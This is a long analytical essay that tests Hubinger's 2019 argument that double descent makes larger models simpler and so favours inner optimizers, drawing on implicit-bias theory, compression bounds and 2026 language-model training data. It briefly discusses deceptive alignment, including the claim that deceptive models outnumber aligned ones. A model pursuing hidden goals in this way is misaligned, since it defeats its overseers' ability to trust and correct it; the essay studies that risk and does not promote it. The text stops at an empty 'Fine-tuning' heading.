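Together, the two posts contain this argument:

1. Past the interpolation threshold, all further gains in test performance come from an implicit prior.
2. That prior is roughly a preference for simplicity, so among models that fit the same data perfectly, the larger ones are simpler.
3. Powerful AI systems train in this regime.
4. Simplicity favours inner optimizers and simple proxy goals.

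Therefore, making systems larger does not remove the pressure towards inner optimizers with the wrong goals.

Premise 1 closely follows Belkin and colleagues. They asked why some models with zero training error predict better than others, and answered that a larger class of functions includes some that better match the appropriate inductive bias.

Premise 2 comes only partly from Belkin's and Nakkiran's groups. Belkin's group invoked Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation compatible with the observations. But by "simpler" they meant smoother, as measured by a norm on functions, and they recommended this bias only for the kinds of problem they had studied. Hubinger's quotation of the passage omits the words about smoothness and norms, so readers see only that larger classes contain "simpler" functions. Nakkiran's group was more cautious about the bias,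 writing that stochastic gradient descent finds the good models "for reasons we don't yet understand", wording that the online primer *Double Descent* repeats.

Hubinger extended the word "simplicity" to cover low Kolmogorov complexity, where Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Hubinger thought that larger models probably do not have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain a lot of noise, but suspected that they would if one could count only their "essential complexity". Hubinger did not measure this quantity and instead used Occam's razor to argue that if two models fit equally well and one generalizes better, that one must be simpler. This inference works only for readers who already accept that stochastic gradient descent is biased towards simplicity, as Hubinger acknowledged.

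Hubinger narrowed the claim after publication. Matthew Barnett, another alignment writer, asked whether a person's mental model of a dog is supposed to be simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger replied that double descent definitely supports the claim only for models trained on the same dataset to zero training error, and that a brain has learned from far more data than any classifier. Hubinger had originally ended the post by writing that larger models generalize better because they are simpler and not because they are more complex, but later changed this to say that they "can" generalize better by being simpler as well as by fitting the data better.

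Hubinger added premise 3, and the follow-up states it only as a condition, for readers who suspect that modern machine learning is mostly in that regime. Belkin and colleagues had written that the classical U-shaped curve is the better guide when a dataset is too large for the network to fit exactly, as ImageNet was for many networks. Hubinger accepted that larger models may well be more complex before they reach zero training error. But inductive biases also matter when training is short, because the data have not yet had much influence. Hubinger argued that they matter little only at the threshold itself.

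Premise 4 comes from the earlier paper on inner optimizers, in which Hubinger and colleagues gave compactness as a reason to expect learned search. Double descent adds no evidence for the premise.

Hubinger's 6 December post treated double descent as evidence for biases that favour inner optimizers. The follow-up drops the speed prior and uses double descent to answer anyone who agrees that simplicity favours inner optimizers but expects the effect to fade with scale. If double descent turned out to be irrelevant to large systems, Hubinger would lose that answer, but the older reasons for expecting inner optimizers would be unaffected.

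### Reception

Shah covered the result in two issues of the Alignment Newsletter. In the 18 December issue, Shah admitted having been wrong to dismiss double descent after reading Belkin and colleagues. Shah had dismissed it because the learning method in their experiments seemed to change at the threshold, where the forests began to average several trees and the neural networks stopped reusing weights. Shah read their graphs as showing test accuracy at the threshold of about 80% with reused weights and 85% without. Shah also objected that the random-feature models begin choosing the minimum-norm solution only past the threshold. This objection is weaker, because gradient descent from zero would give the same solutions on both sides without a change of method.

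The experiments by Nakkiran's group persuaded Shah that "there is something real going on", although they relied on label noise and used narrower networks than usual. Shah still found the usual explanation puzzling, because whatever bias chooses between exact fits also operates earlier in training and so should also help at the threshold. Shah tentatively suggested that each training example blocks movement in one direction of parameter space, because moving that way would raise training error. When there are as many examples as parameters, regularization has no free direction in which to move the model towards a simpler fit. Adding parameters creates free directions again. The two-weight regression behaves this way, but Shah noted that the idea does not explain a second descent during training.

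Shah accepted the effect but not Hubinger's inference from it. In the Alignment Newsletter of 26 December, Shah was still unconvinced that double descent is always present, and so distrusted counterintuitive conclusions such as "larger models are simpler". Shah had also reversed the argument in a comment to Hubinger, reasoning that because larger models are more complex, something strange must be going on in double descent.

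Shah objected to premise 3, expecting powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterized, with far more training data than they can fit exactly. The person who replied, apparently Hubinger, broadly agreed but argued that double descent still shows that larger models can improve by becoming simpler. Shah also thought the case for inner optimizers should not depend on premise 3, because humans are underparameterized too and should count as inner optimizers.

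Other commenters questioned the remaining steps. samsamoa objected that early stopping removes the peak and that larger models and better inductive biases both improve performance smoothly at every size. Hubinger agreed about the peak but replied that the broader point was why bigger models are better. John Maxwell asked whether "simple" meant smooth or short to describe, and doubted that a bias towards either would lead training to produce inner optimizers.

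About a year later, LessWrong users reviewed and voted on the forum's 2019 posts. *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (2021) reports that 88 people evaluated 116 posts. Among users with high standing on the site, the introduction to the inner-optimizer paper came second, and neither double descent post reached the top 15. LessWrong still included Hubinger's summary in *The Engines of Cognition*, a printed selection of that year's posts. The table of contents in *Book Launch* (2021) does not list the follow-up. Some readers valued the summary mainly as an explanation of machine learning. One of them, who disclaimed expertise, wrote that understanding double descent had noticeably changed their estimate of when advanced AI will arrive.

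Few alignment posts took double descent as their main subject. The AI Alignment Forum's *Double Descent* page lists five, including Hubinger's summary and two issues of Shah's newsletter. But writers kept linking to Hubinger's posts into 2026, in discussions of inner optimizers, speed priors and counting arguments. A link does not necessarily mean that the writer relied on double descent. For example, Mark Xu's *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* (2020) links to Hubinger's follow-up, but its main argument is that deceptive models outnumber aligned ones and that training is likely to reach them sooner.

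Hubinger's 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, links to the 6 December summary. Its scenario of low path dependence, in which similar training runs end at the same simple solution, closely resembles the 2019 account of what happens past the interpolation threshold. However, Hubinger cited work by Mingard's group and grokking as evidence for the scenario. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic performs badly on new problems for a long time, then settles on an exact algorithm.

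## Whether larger models are simpler

Premises 1 and 2 of Hubinger's argument, both about learning, are that an implicit prior produces the gains past the interpolation threshold and that this prior makes larger models simpler. Shah's objection that such a prior should also help at the threshold applies to both.

### Breaking ties

Hubinger replied that training selects models almost entirely by their loss, and that its biases only break ties between models that fit equally well. At the threshold, very few of the models that training can reach have zero training error, so there are few ties to break. Shah was not persuaded, because ordinary training adds a penalty on large weights to the loss at every step, and this penalty applies even when there are no ties to break. Shah asked how a bias could break ties past the threshold but have no effect before it.

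*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that in linear regression, gradient descent converges to the best fit closest to its starting point. When training runs to convergence, this bias acts only as a tie-breaker between best fits. If many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches, but if only one does, gradient descent ends there however far away it is.

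Gradient descent has more effect before it converges. In the two-weight regression described earlier, the only exact fit to the first two data points is (−3, 0), with a squared error of 17. Gradient descent closes the gap to this fit about 119 times faster in one direction than in the other. If training stops once it has covered the fast direction, the weights are about (−0.25, 0.83) and the squared error is 1.6. A ridge penalty also helps at the threshold. So Shah was right about training that includes a penalty or stops early, which often produces no peak. Hubinger's reply fits the main ResNet18 experiment better, because that experiment used no weight decay and ran for 4,000 epochs.

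The linear case contradicts another of Hubinger's claims, that biases matter little only at the threshold. With more data points than weights, least squares normally has a single solution, and gradient descent finds it from any starting point. The bias therefore has no effect on fully trained models below the threshold either.

In classification, two networks that tie at zero training error can still have different losses. Networks that sort inputs into two classes usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is positive if the answer is correct and grows with the network's confidence in the correct class. This loss is 0.31 at m = 1 and 0.007 at m = 5. It never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps changing a network after it classifies every training image correctly. For linear classifiers, Vardi reports that this extra training very slowly moves the boundary towards the position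 with the widest margin between the classes.

Premise 1 is therefore easiest to defend when squared loss is exactly zero. But in that case it nearly restates the definition of inductive bias, and it doesn't specify what the bias is. A later commenter on Hubinger's summary, apparently Shah, preferred the variance explanation from Yang and colleagues and guessed that Hubinger's arguments would not hold up if rewritten in those terms.

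### The same functions written differently

A reader of Hubinger's summary found that the code for the polynomial demonstration by Nakkiran's group used Legendre polynomials. When the reader switched to plain powers of x, a fit of degree 100,000 looked worse than one of degree 20. Nakkiran replied that the choice of basis changes the implicit bias of gradient descent, much as the choice of architecture does in a neural network.

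A straight line through a single point is enough to show this. Suppose the point is x = 1, y = 2, and we take the minimum-norm solution each time:

| How we write the model | Minimum-norm fit | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| y = a + b(x/10) | y = 1.98 + 0.02x | 2.04 |
| y = a + bx | y = 1 + x | 4 |
| y = a + b(10x) | y = 0.02 + 1.98x | 5.96 |

All three models can represent the same lines. Dividing x by 10 means that b must be ten times larger to produce the same slope, so the rule, which favors small coefficients, selects a nearly flat line. Multiplying x by 10 has the opposite effect.

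Vardi describes the same dependence in linear networks, which have several layers but can compute only linear functions. When every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, training as a classifier favours small weights in the ordinary sense. When each unit connects to just one unit in the next layer, training favours sparse solutions, which use few of the input features. Suppose the only training example has features (2, 1) and belongs to the positive class. The small-weight solution weights the two features in the ratio 2 to 1, while the sparse one uses only the first. On a new input (1, −3), the small-weight solution gives 2 − 3 = −1 and classifies the input as negative, while the sparse one classifies it as positive.

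Even for a single architecture, the bias can change with the size of the starting weights and when training stops. Vardi adds that the bias of networks such as ResNets, which the main double descent experiments used, is "not well-understood".

Hubinger later co-wrote *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), which asks whether someone could inspect two finished networks and tell which of them training is more likely to produce. If the outcome depends on the order in which a network learns its parts, no fixed measure such as simplicity will give the answer. The post takes no firm position on whether the outcome depends on that order, but premise 2 requires that a fixed measure work.

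### What "simple" means

John Maxwell suggested that people in the discussion stop using the word "simple", because it usually meant either smooth or short to describe. A random walk is smooth in that it never moves far in one step, but describing it means recording every step, which takes about 1,000 bits for 1,000 random up-or-down steps. A tall square wave jumps abruptly between two heights, but a few numbers describe it completely. Penalizing large weights makes a model smoother without shortening its description. Rounding the weights to fewer digits does shorten it, but doesn't make the model smoother. Maxwell knew of no argument that the two properties should go together.

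The difference matters because the case for expecting inner optimizers is about description length. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger defines an algorithm's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write it. Maxwell added that even if gradient descent finds compressible functions, and inner optimizers are compressible, the functions it finds need not include any inner optimizers.

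The 2019 debate drew on experiments that measured other things. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) added another measure, effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions in parameter space the data determine.

| Sense of "simple" | Meaning | Evidence as models grow past the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Few parameters | Fewer adjustable numbers | Larger models are less simple by definition |
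| Small norm | Smaller parameter values | Belkin and colleagues measured a fall in random-feature models |
| Smooth | Output changes gradually with input | Belkin and colleagues showed this in a small illustration |
| Short description | A shorter program or file reproduces the model | Neither Belkin's nor Nakkiran's group measured it |
| Low effective dimensionality | The data fix fewer directions | Maddox and colleagues measured a fall in image networks |

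Nakkiran's group reported training and test error for their deep networks, which are not measures of simplicity in any of these senses.

According to one theoretical argument, networks favour functions with short descriptions. Suppose one in every 1,024 random settings of a network's parameters computes a certain function. An efficient code can then identify that function in about 10 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the network. Functions that random parameters often produce must therefore have fairly short descriptions. Shah found this unconvincing as an explanation of why networks generalize, because it seemed to apply to any learning algorithm. Shah still thought the conclusion was probably mostly correct, based on the empirical evidence. One of the researchers behind the argument replied that it applies only if many parameter settings produce the same function and some functions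 have many more settings than others, but agreed that it does not identify the mechanism.

The argument also shows only that functions which random parameters often produce have short descriptions. Random parameters may still almost never produce some functions with short descriptions.

### Does better generalization prove simplicity?

In a footnote, Hubinger uses Occam's razor to infer greater simplicity from better generalization. But under Occam's razor, we prefer the simpler hypothesis because it will probably predict better. It does not follow that a hypothesis that predicts better is simpler, since a complicated one can be right.

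The polynomials from the background section are a counterexample. Of the two exact fits, the fifth-degree curve with c = −1/12 was right at x = 5 and the fourth-degree curve was far off. Between 0 and 4, though, the fourth-degree curve is slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.33 against 0.36. If the better predictor were always the simpler one, which curve was simpler would depend on where we put the test points, even though the curves themselves stayed the same.

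If "simpler" means "generalizes better", premise 2 only restates the observation that test error falls. For it to add anything, simplicity must be measured independently of test performance.

The norm is such a measure, and for linear models it supports part of the premise. Adding a feature cannot increase the norm of the minimum-norm solution, because the old solution, with a zero for the new weight, still fits the data exactly. Larger models are therefore at least as simple by this measure, which does not depend on test error. This holds even if the new features are useless, so it cannot explain why larger models predict better. Suppose the answer always equals the first feature, and both are 1 in the only training example. A model with only that feature learns the correct weight, 1. If we add an irrelevant feature that also happens to be 1 in this example, the minimum-norm solution becomes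 (0.5, 0.5), and its squared norm falls from 1 to 0.5. On a new input (1, −1), the larger model predicts 0 instead of the correct 1, despite its smaller norm.

Bayesian statistics has its own form of Occam's razor, which compares models by the probability each assigned to the training data before being fitted to it. This usually penalizes extra parameters, but Polson and Sokolov argue in *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) that it is compatible with double descent, because a model with many parameters can still predict well if it has a good prior on those parameters given the model's size.

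Wilson makes a similar point about a standard textbook example that gives every coefficient of a polynomial the same prior, and in which the Bayesian comparison favours an intermediate degree. A fifteenth-degree polynomial whose coefficients are all around 1 reaches tens of thousands at x = 2, so it would rarely produce ordinary-looking data. If the prior favours smaller coefficients on higher powers, the comparison need not penalize a high degree. On this account, a large model predicts well because its prior suits the problem, and Hubinger's footnote omits this role of the prior. The prior may favour simple functions, but the number of parameters does not show whether it does.

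### Counting what the data determine

Maddox and colleagues tested a measure that uses only the training data. They start from the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. Each of its eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, gives the curvature in one direction. The effective dimensionality is

N = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …

where z is a positive constant. A direction with curvature far above z adds almost 1, and one with curvature far below z adds almost nothing. With eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 and z = 1, the sum is 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, so the data determine about one and a half of the three parameters.

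For Bayesian linear regression with k parameters and n data points, where n is less than k, the group proved that there are k − n directions in which the data leave the posterior as spread out as the prior. In trained deep networks, they could also move the parameters in many directions with almost no effect on predictions for training or test inputs.

Maddox and colleagues then trained ResNet18 networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. Training loss fell towards zero, while test loss fell, rose and fell again. Once training loss was low, effective dimensionality fell as width increased, closely tracking the second descent in test loss. Wilson later repeated the comparison with ResNet18 and with a linear model built from weakly informative features. In both, effective dimensionality rose until the threshold and then fell.

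These results are the best direct support for premise 2 in image networks, because they show that a measure other than test error falls as the networks grow. They also avoid the circularity, since the measure doesn't use the test data. The group interpreted the fall as better compression, reasoning that directions that hardly affect the predictions carry no extra information about the function.

But the result depends on whether the network grows wider or deeper. Maddox and colleagues also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks, the usual type for images, on the same dataset. Wide, shallow networks had low training loss but high test loss and high effective dimensionality, while greater depth lowered effective dimensionality. Two networks with the same number of parameters could therefore differ considerably in effective dimensionality and test loss.

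Like the norm, effective dimensionality depends on how we parameterize the model. A network that computes y = abx and has learned from one example, x = 1 and y = 1, can have parameters (a, b) = (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), which give the same function. If the loss is half the squared error, its largest curvature is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so with z = 1 the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for the first and 0.99 for the second. For this reason, Maddox and colleagues compare only models with the same parameterization. Their measure can show that one trained network is less sensitive to its parameters than another of the same kind, but it does not give the length of the shortest program for the function.

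Wilson argues that wider networks end up in such solutions because adding parameters increases the volume of flat regions, where the loss barely changes, faster than the volume of regions that overfit. Training then reaches flat solutions more easily, and flat solutions are usually easier to compress. Wilson supports this with experiments by Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that much of the bias toward solutions that generalize comes from the architecture. Hubinger had attributed the prior to the architecture and the training algorithm together, so the finding narrows that claim without refuting it. Wilson still calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger compression bias.

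### Trees, boosting and linear regression

Another interpretation of the curve is that parameter count is the wrong horizontal axis. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examined the experiments by Belkin's group that did not use neural networks. They found that each experiment added parameters in two ways, and that the second descent began where the experimenters switched from one to the other.

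The switch is easiest to see in the forests, where the horizontal axis changed from leaves to trees. When Curth and colleagues varied each while holding the other fixed, adding leaves produced the classical U shape or a curve that fell and levelled off, while adding trees lowered the error and never raised it. They could move or remove the peak by switching from leaves to trees earlier.

They found the same in gradient boosting, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Belkin's group had added trees until training error was close to zero and then averaged several independently boosted models. Test error fell a second time only after the averaging began.

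Linear regression was harder to analyze because the experimenters seemed only to add random features. Curth and colleagues proved that with n data points and more than n features, the minimum-norm solution makes the same predictions as a two-step method. The method first combines all the features into n new ones, using the inputs but not the labels, and then fits ordinary least squares with n weights. Beyond n features, adding more therefore keeps the number of fitted weights at n, but each weight applies to a combination of more of the original features.

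The group separated the two effects by choosing how many combinations to fit. Fitting more combinations gave a U-shaped error curve, while adding features with the number of combinations fixed lowered the error. By alternating between the two, the group could produce several peaks, including some well past the usual threshold. In linear regression, though, gradient descent from zero switches from the first to the second automatically.

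Curth and colleagues also replaced the raw parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Each method they studied predicts a weighted sum of the training labels. To compute the effective number, they square the weights for each input, add them up, average the sums over the inputs of interest and multiply by the number of training examples. For instance, a method that averages the labels of the five nearest of 100 training examples gives each of those five a weight of 1/5, so its effective number of parameters is 100 × 5 × (1/5)² = 20.

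The double descent curves folded back into roughly the classical U shape when plotted against the effective number of parameters, because that number did not rise after the threshold. In the two-weight regression, for new inputs that vary equally in all directions, the effective number is 0.1 with one data point, 22 with two and 3.3 with three. The value of 22 means that at the threshold, where there are two data points, the two-parameter model responds to its labels as strongly as a stable model with 22 parameters.

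The same sum of squared weights determines how much label noise adds to the variance of a prediction, so the new axis partly restates the variance explanation. A low value means that a model is insensitive to noise, not that it has a short description.

Curth and colleagues' results remove much of the support that Belkin's forests and boosted trees gave to a universal law, and they reinterpret the linear case. The paper did not study deep networks, and its results do not explain the ResNet18 or Transformer curves.

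### Adding models in order of simplicity

Hubinger's account of double descent can be tested. If the second descent happens because simpler exact fits become available late, the second descent should disappear when models become available in order of simplicity. In the invented example with bit counts, the learner would never have adopted the contorted exact fit if the simpler one had become available first. Test error would have fallen from 30% to 20% to 15% and stayed there.

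Whether real models pass the test depends on what "simple" means. If it means low degree, ordinary polynomial regression already adds the simplest models first, one power at a time. Yet with Legendre polynomials and the minimum-norm rule, test error peaks when the degree is just high enough for an exact fit, and then falls. The lowest-degree exact fit predicts new data poorly, and higher-degree exact fits with smaller coefficients do better.

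If "simple" means a small norm, the second descent disappears. In the two-weight regression with two data points, we can limit the length of the weight vector and choose the best-fitting weights at each limit. As we raise the limit, the squared error starts at 2, falls to about 1.7 when the limit is near 0.5, and climbs to 17 when the limit reaches 3 and the exact fit becomes available. Raising the limit further changes nothing. The curve is a classical U, much like those Curth and colleagues obtained with their effective number of parameters.

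Neither version tests simplicity in the sense Hubinger's argument needs. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers could only order models by a substitute for it, such as the size of a compressed file. And since overfitting remained in the norm-ordered example, removing the second descent would not show that the simplest exact fit is a good one.

### Compression and language models

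File size at least brings the evidence closer to description length. Wilson explains why it matters for generalization with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained model in bits, given its architecture. The size of a compressed file of the model gives an upper limit on K. With 50,000 examples, zero training error and δ = 0.05, a model that needs 8,000 bits has a true error of at most about 24%. If it needs 2,000 bits, the limit is about 12%. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula.

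The sound version of Hubinger's inference is that a short description guarantees good average performance on new cases from the same distribution. The converse does not hold, because a model with a long description can also have a low true error, even though the bound is too loose to guarantee it.

Such bounds can be informative for image networks. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues for a CIFAR-10 network that has millions of parameters. It guarantees, with a confidence of 95% or more, that the network's true error is no higher than 16.6%. The same work tracks double descent and finds that, in the second descent, larger networks with similar training error can be more compressible. Wilson states the general finding strongly, saying that trained models with more parameters compress to a smaller size than models with fewer. If that holds widely, it supports premise 2 in a sense close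 to the one Hubinger intended. But compressed size also depends on the compression method, so a smaller file could partly reflect a method that suits large networks better.

For language models, Wilson relies on Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that larger models generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity, and that this preference helps models learn from examples in their input. This is evidence that larger models have a stronger bias toward simple output. It does not show that the networks themselves are simpler, because a network with a very long description can still print the same letter a thousand times.

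Wilson also cites Finzi and colleagues (2025) for bounds that apply to language models and are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how model size and training data should grow together for a given amount of computation. Under these laws a larger model also trains on more data, whereas premise 2 compares models trained on the same data.

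## Whether today's largest models train in the regime the argument needs

Premise 3 of the 2019 argument is that powerful AI systems train past the interpolation threshold. Shah expected these systems to have too much training data to pass it, and noted that the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, still underfit its training text.

Hubinger claims that the prior matters everywhere except at the interpolation threshold. If he is right, the argument's conclusion would hold even if today's largest models don't train in the regime it assumes. The commenter samsamoa objects that double descent appears only when a model trains for far longer than necessary, which would make the threshold irrelevant to realistic training.

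### Growing the data and growing the model

These claims are hard to compare because the debate often treated growth as a single process. The Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, separates its two parts:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens (words or parts of words), and E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are fitted constants. Increasing D with N fixed shrinks only the last term and moves the model away from the point where it could memorize all its training data. Increasing N with D fixed shrinks only the middle term and moves the model towards that point and eventually past it. Hubinger's claim that larger models are simpler concerns only this second kind of growth.

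In practice, developers increase both parameters and training data. The Chinchilla recipe calls for about 20 tokens per parameter at every model size (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-training under infinite compute*). A model with ten times the parameters therefore gets ten times the text, and its position relative to the interpolation threshold hardly changes. Scaling this way doesn't by itself make the prior negligible or decisive.

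### Tokens per parameter

Language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a large body of text. The leading closed labs do not publish the sizes of their newest models and datasets, but some developers of open-weight models do. DeepSeek (2026) trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens:

33 trillion ÷ 1.6 trillion ≈ 21 tokens per parameter

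V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, 49 billion, for each token. The ratio is about 670 if we count only those active parameters. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives figures for a model of the same type.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 | 670 |
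| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 | 2,460 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 36 | 360 |

In linear regression, the interpolation threshold is at one data point per parameter. Language models have no such fixed ratio, because tokens differ in how much there is to memorize and parameters differ in how much they can store.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured both in bits. They first trained small Transformers, with up to 20 million parameters, on random tokens. Random tokens contain no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. As the dataset grew, the amount a model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, which they called its capacity. They then trained on real text. Test loss got worse as the information in the dataset approached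 the model's capacity, and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. On this evidence, the threshold lies roughly where

tokens × bits per token = parameters × bits per parameter

The random tokens came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each carried 11 bits and the threshold was 3.6/11 ≈ 0.33 tokens per parameter. Ordinary text carries fewer bits per token. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough figure for the loss of a model with 800 million parameters, equivalent to about 2.9 bits per token, which would put the threshold near 1.2 tokens per parameter. Capacity also varies between models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter in another family of very small Transformers. The ratio of tokens to parameters also doesn't measure how often the same text recurs, or whether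 training lasts long enough to memorize it.

For V4-Pro, the margin is wide enough that these uncertainties hardly matter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 5.8 trillion bits. Its 33 trillion tokens would fit only if they contained less than 0.17 bits each on average, about a seventeenth of the figure for ordinary text. A stronger model predicts text better, which lowers that figure, but not nearly that much. The 3.6-bit measurement comes from small models and may not hold for a mixture-of-experts model this large, but even if every parameter stored 16 bits, the limit would be only 0.78 bits per token.

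Shah was therefore right about pretraining. Hubinger's claim covers only models with zero training error, so double descent does not show that larger pretrained models are simpler. The fallback claim that the prior also matters below the interpolation threshold remains plausible for neural networks, since many different networks may reach almost the same loss. But it needs evidence other than double descent, because the second descent occurs above the threshold.

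In Hubinger's account, spare parameters help by providing a larger set of exact fits from which training can select. Morris and colleagues suggest a nearly opposite effect as one theory of why test loss falls, in which a model without room to memorize each example must share information between examples and therefore generalizes. If so, a shortage of capacity could also push models towards compact rules, and that pressure would depend on having more data than the model can memorize.

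### Single passes and early stopping

Models rarely train on the same text for more than one epoch, according to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026). In a single pass over unrepeated text, each batch is new to the model, so the training loss on that batch, measured just before the update, estimates the test loss. A large gap between training and test loss therefore cannot develop the way it does when a network sees the same photographs thousands of times.

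This supports samsamoa's conclusion for a slightly different reason. NVIDIA planned its learning-rate schedule around 20 trillion tokens and lowered the rate over the last 5 trillion, rather than relying on early stopping. Such a run ends when it has used the planned amount of text, long before the model could memorize all of it.

This fits Jeffares and van der Schaar's observation that scaling studies, such as those by Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups, generally don't show double descent. However, a smooth curve isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold a model is on, because regularization can also remove the peak. Kim and colleagues point out that in Kaplan's study, loss eventually rose as models grew while the dataset stayed fixed.

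When training continues for many passes, the evidence mostly favours samsamoa. In the image generators of *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, double descent over model size appeared only after enough updates, and its peak moved towards smaller networks as training went on. In the larger networks, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. But every sufficiently flexible network eventually turned back towards memorization, so the second descent was temporary, unlike the one in image classifiers. Stephenson and Lee, however, warn that early stopping can halt a run at the first minimum when a later one would be better.

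### A small amount of repeated text

Hernandez and colleagues produced double descent in language models by repeating a small part of the training text. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens. In one set of runs, 90% of these were unique, and the other 10% came from repeating a smaller sample. Repeating a large sample a few times or a tiny sample very often did little harm, and the damage peaked in between. For a model with 800 million parameters, the worst case was repeating about 100 million tokens 100 times, which raised its test loss almost to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

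The peak coincided with the training loss on the repeated text approaching zero, as at an ordinary interpolation threshold. Larger models could also recover some of the lost performance. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with a billion parameters performed like one 0.8 times its size. When the group raised the share of repeated text in the training data to 90%, the test loss of some models fell, rose and fell again during training. At 50%, the loss stayed level for a long period instead of rising.

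Rough arithmetic shows why training would favour memorization even when it does this much harm. Hernandez and colleagues put the loss of an 800-million-parameter model at 2.0 and that of a model half the size at 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but performs like the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so gradient descent favors the exchange. The group suspected that the damage is worst when memorizing the sample uses a large fraction of the model's capacity. Measurements by Morris and colleagues suggest that the fraction is smaller. At 2.9 bits per token, 100 million tokens contain 290 million bits, about a tenth of what 800 million parameters could store. Either the model memorizes inefficiently in such a run, or something besides storage capacity contributes to the damage.

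Memorization also weakened the models' general ability to copy. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the most harmful rate, models copied a passage from their input only as well as models a third of their size, although their overall test loss was no worse than that of models 15% smaller. Induction heads, the parts of the network that continue a pattern by copying, also deteriorated. Near the peak, stored text replaced a short, reusable procedure, which fits Hubinger's account of the threshold.

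A model can therefore be underparameterized for its dataset as a whole and still memorize part of it. Developers repeat some text because they consider it high quality, and they fail to remove some accidental duplicates. But the peak in these experiments depended on how often the sample was repeated, so it isn't evidence that a whole pretraining run takes place past the threshold.

### Many passes over limited text

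Pretraining may come closer to the threshold if developers run short of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. They simulated such a shortage by training models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the Chinchilla ratio.

With the usual weight decay of 0.1, test loss eventually rose if the models made too many passes or had too many parameters. Even with the best number of passes for each size, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. The group then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of passes. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the standard value. Test loss now fell steadily with size, approximately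 following

loss = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. The formula gives 3.78 for 150 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the theory for overparameterized regression, in which optimal regularization removes double descent.

These models had many more parameters than tokens, as premise 3 requires, but they improved steadily with size only when training explicitly and strongly penalized large weights. The implicit prior of premise 1 was not enough at the four sizes tested, though a second descent could still occur in larger models.

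Averaging the predictions of separate models helped even more. Three models with 300 million parameters each together achieved a loss below 3.43, the limit the formula predicts for a single infinitely large model. The three differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, and varying either one alone gave most of the benefit. The data had therefore left much about each model undetermined, as Hubinger would expect. But if making a single model larger were enough to find the best solution consistent with the data, a few small models should not have beaten the predicted limit for a single model.

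Work on larger or more varied sets of runs reports similar overfitting:

- In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), test loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose while training loss continued to fall. Larger models reached the minimum sooner.
- *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla formula. The penalty grows more than proportionally with the number of repeats and with the ratio of model capacity to unique text.
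- *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that a bigger dataset can tolerate more passes before repetition falls clearly behind new text.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the broadest test of increasing model size while holding the data fixed. Its models learn to restore corrupted text instead of always predicting the next token. Across 24,000 runs with different model sizes, datasets and numbers of passes, test loss usually fell and then rose as the models grew. A minority of runs showed double descent, so it can occur in language models, but it is a poor guide to what usually happens when a model grows and its training text stays the same.

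### Fine-tuning

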